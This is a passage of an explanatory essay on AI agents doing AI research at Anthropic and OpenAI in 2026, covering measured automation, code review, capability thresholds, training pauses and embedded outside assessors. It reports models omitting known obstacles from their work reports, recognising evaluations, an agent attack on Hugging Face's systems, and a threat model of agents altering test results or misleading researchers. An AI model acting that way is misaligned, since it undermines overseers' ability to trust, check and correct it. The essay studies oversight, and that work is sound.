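All these programs make far more attempts than people could judge, so they need a goal that a computer can score. Lenat listed such a goal among the conditions for automated discovery. He thought exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, was a hopeless subject for a program like EURISKO because a computer could not carry out the experiments, even though almost everything in the field was still undiscovered. A simulation can replace real experiments, but it limits what the program can learn. Lenat wrote that a program using a simulator built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would never arrive at Einstein's.

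Writing the score can be a large part of the research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out how to state their goals. They often discovered a missing requirement only when they saw a solution that ignored it, then changed the problem or the scoring and ran the search again. Carlini had the same experience with the tests for his C compiler.

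Other people had already done this work for the Darwin Gödel Machine by collecting the programming tasks and writing tests for the answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version could change its tasks as it improves, so a fixed benchmark would no longer limit it. People would then also have to check whether the new tasks still measured anything they wanted to measure.

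## AI agents in the laboratories that build AI models

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite the code around their language model, but others had to train the model itself. At Anthropic and OpenAI, staff now hand much of their daily work to agents running on the companies' own models. Both companies published measurements of this in 2026. Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves, and in several cases they used one of their own AI models to do the measuring.

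### What building a model involves

A company improves its models through many small experiments. Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn arithmetic better if it saw easy problems before hard ones. Someone decides whether testing this is worth the computing time. The team then designs an experiment, perhaps training one small model on the problems in that order and another on the same problems shuffled, and chooses a test to compare them. Someone writes the code that sorts the problems, trains the models and runs the test. Someone also watches the training, because a run can crash or continue for days with a bug that makes it worthless. At the end, the team judges whether the difference is real and whether a much larger model would show it too. If so, the idea may go into the company's next main model.

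OpenAI points out that capabilities advance only when all the steps in AI development go right together, so a failure in one can hold up the rest. Anthropic divides the steps into engineering (code, infrastructure and training runs) and research (deciding what to test and interpreting the results). It says people still supply the goal in engineering but no longer have to supply the method.

### Writing the code

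Anthropic calculated that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits in early 2025. It did this by tracing which lines Claude had written. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining code includes files that other software generated.

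The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Lines of code were already a poor measure in 1957, when a compiler turned one programmer's 47 FORTRAN statements into about 1,000 machine instructions.

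In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the real figure was somewhat lower, and cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

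Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude, the errors would probably have stayed, so the estimate doesn't measure time that Anthropic saved.

Anthropic measures Claude's success rate by having another Claude model read records of programming sessions and judge whether the agent clearly succeeded without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. The work took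 about two hours. Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days.

Code also has to be clear enough for the next engineer to build on. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though not all agree.

### Experiments with a fixed score

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model changes the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

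Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve's improvement to the code Google used for Gemini saved 1% of the training time. The test is better evidence of how the models compare with each other, since they all had the same starting code and goal, and it shows a very large gain in eleven months.

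A second experiment left more to the agents. Anthropic gave them an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment had a floor, the weak supervisor's own score, and a ceiling, the strong model's score after training on correct answers. The researchers measured success by how much of the distance between the two a method recovered:

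$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{score reached}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, while the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

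The agents also worked far longer, for 800 hours in total, compared with 80 for two people working forty hours each. So the result doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher. But the agents' computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour, so a company can afford many such hours.

People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit had a similar weakness and scored lower on another part of the same chip. Agents can search hard for a high score in the setting where people measure it, but someone still has to check whether the result holds elsewhere.

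### Running and watching the training

OpenAI's figures come from tasks its researchers give agents during ordinary work. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents had succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on these figures, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 72% for answering technical questions. The rate was 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Agents succeeded in launching training runs 35% of the time, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya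 completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

An experiment needs several of these steps in a row. If an agent had to build an environment, launch a run in it and monitor the run, and if the three rates applied independently, it would get through all three without a failure only about 8% of the time:

$$0.29\times 0.35\times 0.79\approx 0.08$$

This calculation is rough, because real steps are not independent and people can correct a failure before the next step begins. But it helps explain why researchers still have to stay involved when agents are good at some of the steps.

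OpenAI's September report explained how the company estimated success rates up to July. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it thought a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could have raised or lowered the rates. It also counted tasks as successful when a person had stepped in. In the preceding six months, people had done so in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Press reports describe the November successes as work that agents did on their own, so the two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing.

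OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to avoid delegating tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. If they began delegating harder tasks, the rate would understate the agents' improvement.

Researchers have delegated more work to agents. In mid-August, the median researcher's agent use would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. By October this had risen to about $2,400, and for the heaviest users it was about $23,000. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as one agent-workday. Between May and October, the average rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day.

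In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few people at OpenAI seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them sparingly and hesitantly. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four at once at peak times, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen.

Agents have also replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from each other. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments weren't working, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere.

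### Choosing what to try next

Both companies report that people are still better at deciding which experiments are worth doing. Anthropic tested this on records of research sessions from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the researcher's step or the tested model's suggestion was better.

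Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% the following April. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was weak. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

How often the model would win overall depends on how common weak moments are. Suppose that a share *q* of all moments are like the weak ones and the rest are like the strong ones, and that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second. It would then win more than half the time only if

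$$0.64\,q+0.20\,(1-q)>0.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>0.68$$

The model would be the better guide only if researchers chose badly at more than two-thirds of the moments. That seems unlikely for skilled people, although many real moments fall somewhere between Anthropic's two groups. The rise from 51% to 64% still shows that newer models give better advice when a researcher is about to make a mistake, but the researcher would have to know when to follow that advice.

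OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and said models had helped carry them out. Infobae reports that the pre-training researchers for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

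People are recalling their own work here, and they may remember their own ideas better than a machine's suggestions. Still, their answers suggest that by late 2026 AI had contributed to at least some of the ideas in a new model. OpenAI's own tests also suggest wider research ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for its ability to improve AI, according to the system card (the safety report published with the model) that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

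Many OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth testing, and produce sloppy work that people have to check closely. One pre-training researcher thought he still had better taste than the models but had no confidence that this would last.

Anthropic doubts that research taste will hold AI back for long. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In the meantime, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. On this view, progress would speed up even if Claude never developed good taste, because each researcher could direct much more work.

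The argument is persuasive about the effort needed to try an idea but less so about the value of choosing well. Anthropic says its employees now have far more ideas, projects and tools than the company can pursue. When ideas are plentiful and computing power is limited, choosing well among them matters more. Anthropic answers that models may lack taste only for a while, as they once lacked the ability to explain jokes. Its next-step test gives this some support, but the test covers only small decisions within a session, which are much easier than choosing a company's research programme.

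### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to combine all these kinds of work in one number. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where no person is involved. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads". Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains this as completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

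In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 5 as an AI system working without a person to find a problem, work out what to do about it, build and test a solution, and put it into use.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal documents and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how people and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then assigned the levels.

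The 26% is therefore Claude's estimate of its own contribution. Levels 3 and 4 also differ partly in how closely a person directs the work, which may be hard to tell from written records. A category could move from one level to the other because engineers had stopped checking each step, even if Claude had not become more reliable. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean producing a quarter of the progress, since one decision about the next main training run may matter more than many routine fixes.

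Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times article that Anthropic's research was becoming "closer and closer to fully autonomous". The rise from under 1% to 26% supports his claim. But moving from level 4 to level 5 would mean removing the supervisor, which a company can decline to do however capable its model becomes.

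### Whether progress itself is faster

Researchers who write more code and run more experiments don't necessarily produce better models sooner. In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company hasn't shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Researchers who ran experiments that month also averaged a record number each. But the company had much more computing power by then, so it can't say how much of the rise was due to agents.

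A survey asked 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced programming agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members, or 30% of its computing power. If six people with the agents would get as much done as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, though the two groups answered different questions. The estimate is also rough, because the choice was hypothetical and some people may have assumed that they could fall back on older agents.

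Testing the finished models measures progress more directly. METR estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. According to Anthropic, the time horizon of the best models used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Among its own models, it reports that Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that.

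Taken alone, these examples show a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't show that progress sped up as agents took over more of the work. The tasks also suit automatic scoring. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

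*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of an index that Epoch AI developed to track the capabilities of leading models. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two versions are comparable, progress at OpenAI was about 17% faster. This difference is small compared with the elevenfold increase in the use of agents, but most of that increase came after May 2026. Models take months to develop, so the effects of the increase may not show up until 2027.

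Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a set of test questions. During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. Researchers can give it text it has never seen and note the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

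OpenAI published the perplexity of a series of its models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, then a big improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model.

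The improvement coincided with the growing use of agents, and it is some of the best published evidence that one part of the work has sped up. But agents may not be the reason, because OpenAI's computing power was also growing. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that OpenAI's method of measurement produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. Changes in how models divide text into tokens can also affect the numbers. Perplexity also leaves out post-training, which probably accounted for most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

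Other evidence points to a modest effect so far. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, even though its staff reported higher output. One would expect this if the steps still limited by people and computing power had sped up much less. The same month, Ramez Naam, who had used Intel as an example in 2010 to argue against runaway machines, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. OpenAI's November figures show a clear rise, but they cover only the jobs that researchers chose to hand over to agents.

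By Cunningham and colleagues' test, AI progress becomes a runaway loop only if each 1% improvement in AI speeds up further improvements by more than 1% without extra people or equipment. Nobody can tell from the companies' figures whether this is happening, because their computing power grew while their models improved. To separate the two effects, a company would have to report how much faster its research went with a better model and the same computing power.

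Sarma, Steratore and colleagues studied AI's role in AI research in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, an October 2026 paper for the research institute RAND. They call the amount of acceleration unclear. They found that no publicly disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and that AI companies don't systematically report how much of the work is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. A month later, OpenAI published interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra that give a first answer, for one company, to how much AI's ideas contribute to a model's improvement.

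Anthropic plans to let several outside organisations check figures like its index, and in October 2026 it gave METR unusually good access to study whether AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report before publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Much of the removed information could be interpreted in more than one way, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it.

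## How people supervise AI that helps build AI

At Anthropic's invitation, METR's researchers checked the company's claims about its pace of research. Anthropic's own staff do the everyday checking, and much of it is code review. Before a change goes into the shared codebase, someone other than its author reads it and approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections. This works as long as people can read code about as fast as their colleagues write it. Anthropic's staff can no longer keep up, because Claude writes most of the code.

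### Code review when the author is a machine

Suppose an engineer sets aside two hours a day to review her team's five daily code changes, which gives her 24 minutes for each. If AI agents raise the number to forty, she has three minutes for each. She can spend more of her day reviewing, let changes pile up, or read less carefully. Anthropic expects its engineers to spend more of their day reviewing, and predicts that once Claude's code is as good as theirs, people will stop writing code and only review it.

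Anthropic has also added an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When the company tested it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. Skilled engineers had already missed those bugs, so this is a real gain.

How much of the gain lasts depends on what the human reviewers do next. Let *h* be the share of bugs that they miss. If the machine catches a third of those, the share that gets through falls to two-thirds of *h*. But people may read less carefully once they know a machine has looked, so that they miss a larger share, *h*′. The benefit is gone when

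$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,h' = h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h' = 1.5\,h$$

People who used to miss 10% of bugs would cancel out the machine's help if they started missing 15%. The true break-even point is probably higher, because bugs that only a careless reader misses should be easier for the machine to catch.

Anthropic's test also covered code its engineers had already written. When Claude reviews code written by Claude, the reviewer may share the author's blind spots. For this reason, Wheeler checked a compiler with a second compiler of different origin. A reviewer built on another company's model would come closer to his method.

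### Whether reviewers become rubber stamps

Reviewers can keep the authority to refuse a change but gradually stop using it. Psychologists have studied how this happens with other machines. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched the gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, while students without an aid noticed the same events 97% of the time.

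A 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published by a company that sells reviewing software, recommended reading at most 400 lines at a sitting because reviewers found fewer faults in longer batches. At that rate, Sumner would have needed about 2,500 sittings to read the million lines of Bun's rewrite. If each sitting took an hour, reading the code that the agents produced in 11 days would have taken him more than a year of full-time work.

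Neither study looked at an AI company, and Anthropic's evidence is ambiguous. For a year, its staff have been correcting, redirecting or taking over from Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the code works. But staff would also intervene less if they had stopped looking closely. Claude's measured success rate would then rise too, because it counts sessions that needed no correction. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single remark, but it is what one would expect from someone who had been approving work without following it.

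A reviewer short of time may also rely on the agent's own account of what it did, which has become slightly less reliable in at least one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they knew about from reports on their work.

Companies could measure rubber-stamping directly. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags, and an AI company could similarly plant known bugs among the changes its engineers review. The share of planted bugs that people caught would be better evidence of human control than the number of changes they approved. Anthropic's June report doesn't include this figure, the time people spend on each change, or how often they reject one.

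### Capability thresholds

Code review checks one change at a time. AI companies also check each new model as a whole, and several use capability thresholds to do so. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. They write the thresholds down in advance so that it is harder to back out of adding safeguards later, when a model is finished and competitors are releasing theirs.

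OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, which covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It counts as Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or several months in which improvements as large as that from its o1 model to o3 took a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. The framework requires strong security for a High model, mainly to prevent theft. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

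GPT-6.2 Astra, the first released model that OpenAI rated High, came out on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that Sol, released the same day, fell below the threshold. Mowshowitz lists the five tests behind the rating:

- Find out why a real OpenAI research experiment failed, from its code and logs.
- Write a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing one, with the same output.
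- Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
- Improve an already trained model at a given task within a fixed budget of time and computing.
- Train a model on data from a machine-learning competition and compare its predictions with known solutions.

In all five tests, a computer can score the answer or compare it with a known one. None measures how well the agents choose experiments worth doing, which OpenAI's researchers regard as the agents' main weakness. Mowshowitz was struck by a huge jump on the third test. He doubts that the tests alone give a good picture, but thinks they are enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff see in daily use.

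Infobae reports a poll that is closer to the threshold's wording. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model, or with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. All but one chose the latest model. The sample is small, and a preference doesn't measure output, but the High rating looks right and perhaps overdue by the framework's comparison. The rating doesn't cover models that OpenAI had used internally and never released.

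The Critical level seems to be further off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen of Epoch AI answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

With the High rating, OpenAI described how a model at this level could cause harm. For example, a research agent could alter test results, write poor training data or give a misleading account of an experiment. The work might look ordinary, get past automated checks and human reviewers, and weaken the research on which later models depend. OpenAI says it responded by widening its monitoring of what models do and strengthening security around internal training and testing. Mowshowitz says these steps "are not nothing", but he doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most.

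Anthropic set different thresholds. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, the lower one was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress, to roughly two years' worth in one. OpenAI's High level depends on how much a model helps people, so a very good assistant that still needs supervision would reach it without crossing Anthropic's lower threshold. Anthropic's upper threshold was stricter because a doubling of the pace was enough to cross it, while OpenAI's requires a fivefold increase.

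The same company sets the threshold, chooses and runs the tests, and decides what the results mean. The results are also getting harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when OpenAI was evaluating it, and a model that behaves differently when tested can seem further from a threshold than it is.

### AI that checks AI

When agents produce more than people can read, the obvious remedy is to have other agents read it. OpenAI has done this to some extent. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models played a significant part in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company.

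Agents have also begun to do research on alignment, the problem of getting AI models to behave as people intend. In Anthropic's experiment, they studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. If people can't follow everything a very capable model does, they might rely on a weaker model that they understand better, provided it can supervise the stronger one reliably. So far the agents' method has worked well only on a small scale.

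People then have to check the checker, usually by sampling. Suppose a model grades 10,000 pieces of work and gets 1% of the grades badly wrong. If a person rereads 100 of them at random, the chance that she sees none of the mistakes is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

She would have to reread about 300 to cut this chance to 5%. If the mistakes matter only in one rare kind of task, a random sample may miss all of them, so she would need some idea of where to look.

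In the summer of 2026, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by its agents on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There was so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, according to their report, which is quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They rated these agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

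The investigators were outsiders with little time, and agents may do better on a routine task such as looking for bugs. But the investigators had no commercial reason to overstate or understate what the tools can do, so their complaint deserves weight. AI checking let three people cover material they could never have read themselves, though it also left them less sure of what they had found.

OpenAI reports that the documented working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area.

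### Deciding to stop

A company that finds a serious fault can stop work, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* describes this as a pause in much of the company's model development. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter controls. OpenAI held back its larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set new safety requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

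The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now prepares safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before its public release.

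The review before staff can use a model matters most here, because a model can help build its successor without ever being released. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. GPT-6 Astra came out within a week of the August restart, which shows that a leading company can pause for weeks and recover. The pauses were short, though, and OpenAI alone decided when they began and ended.

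Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader measures in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: external evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had set out what a meaningful pause would require. Several well-funded companies at or near the frontier of AI, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did so.

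An agreement to pause AI development would be hard to verify. A training run is easy to hide because it uses chips and electricity that a data centre might be using for something else, whereas missile silos are large, have only one purpose, and can be counted by inspectors. Anyone who secretly kept training would take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as proof that verification schemes are possible, but adds that they took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

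Anthropic's offer therefore commits it to very little until somebody builds the means of verification, which it has promised to work on. Anthropic thinks one company could pause immediately, but that this would be of limited use because it would mainly change who was ahead. This is true if the aim is to give governments and the public time to adapt. OpenAI's pauses had the narrower aim of repairing its own safeguards, which a company can do without anyone else pausing.

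Others reject a slowdown. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun argued against it in an online discussion. Ng thought that a pause would delay benefits in fields such as health care and education, and that only governments could enforce one. LeCun accepted regulating products but not research. His distinction works for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, which harms nobody until people use it, but it works less well for a model that does research inside the company, where its mistakes can affect later models before there is any product to regulate. Ng's objection about enforcement is harder to answer, and Anthropic largely shares it, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

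In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that California nonprofits had sued five groups of AI developers. The nonprofits want the court to stop the developers from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems.

### Assessors inside the company

Until 2026, outside checks on AI companies mostly consisted of testing their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. Such tests can show what a finished model does, but they reveal much less about how the company trained it or whether anyone raised doubts in the process.

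Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will spend six weeks at the company judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure). Goodfire will monitor training runs with tools that examine models' inner workings. Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months.

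Mother Jones points out that OpenAI still controls much of the assessors' access. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR said then that assessors would ideally have the same access to code and computers as an employee studying the same questions.

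NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In the text reposted by Head Topics (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

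Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the four organisations are good choices, but that it plainly falls short of employee-level access. Both judgments seem right. Transluce can do its job with a narrow brief, since judging a set of tests mainly requires seeing the tests. But an assessor checking whether reviewers have started approving work without properly checking it would have to watch them work and hear what they tell each other, and OpenAI's restrictions make that difficult.

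### Making the companies report

Embedded assessors can work only at companies that invite them. OpenAI has proposed a rule that would require AI companies to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. It says its own reports are meant to help establish shared measurements and don't signal an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement. RAND researchers had found in October that companies don't report such indicators systematically.

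A rule of this kind would first have to standardize the definitions. Both companies publish a success rate, but OpenAI's September figures included successes that needed a person's help and Anthropic's exclude them, so comparing the two can't show whose agents need more supervision. The rule would also have to specify who may see the evidence behind the numbers, because requiring companies to publish a few indicators would not have restored what Anthropic cut from METR's report.

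## The argument that automated design could outrun human control

Lovelace wrote about whether machines could originate anything, and Butler about whether they could reproduce. Since about 1960, the question has been whether people could still correct machines that had become much faster than them at work and design. A rule that makes AI companies report how fast they are automating research is useful only if people have time to act on the reports.

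### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He wrote that people had used this belief to dismiss Butler's prediction that machines might take control.

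Wiener's main example was a program that played draughts. It gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the pieces won and lost, and adjusted the weights after reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

A programmer who loses a game to his program can still switch it off, but Wiener was mainly concerned that people might act too late. He accepted that they could probably understand any machine they built eventually. But if the machine finishes its task first, their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A driver who sees a wall too late hits it even though his brakes work. An owner who programs a bottle factory to make as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once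 it has started had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

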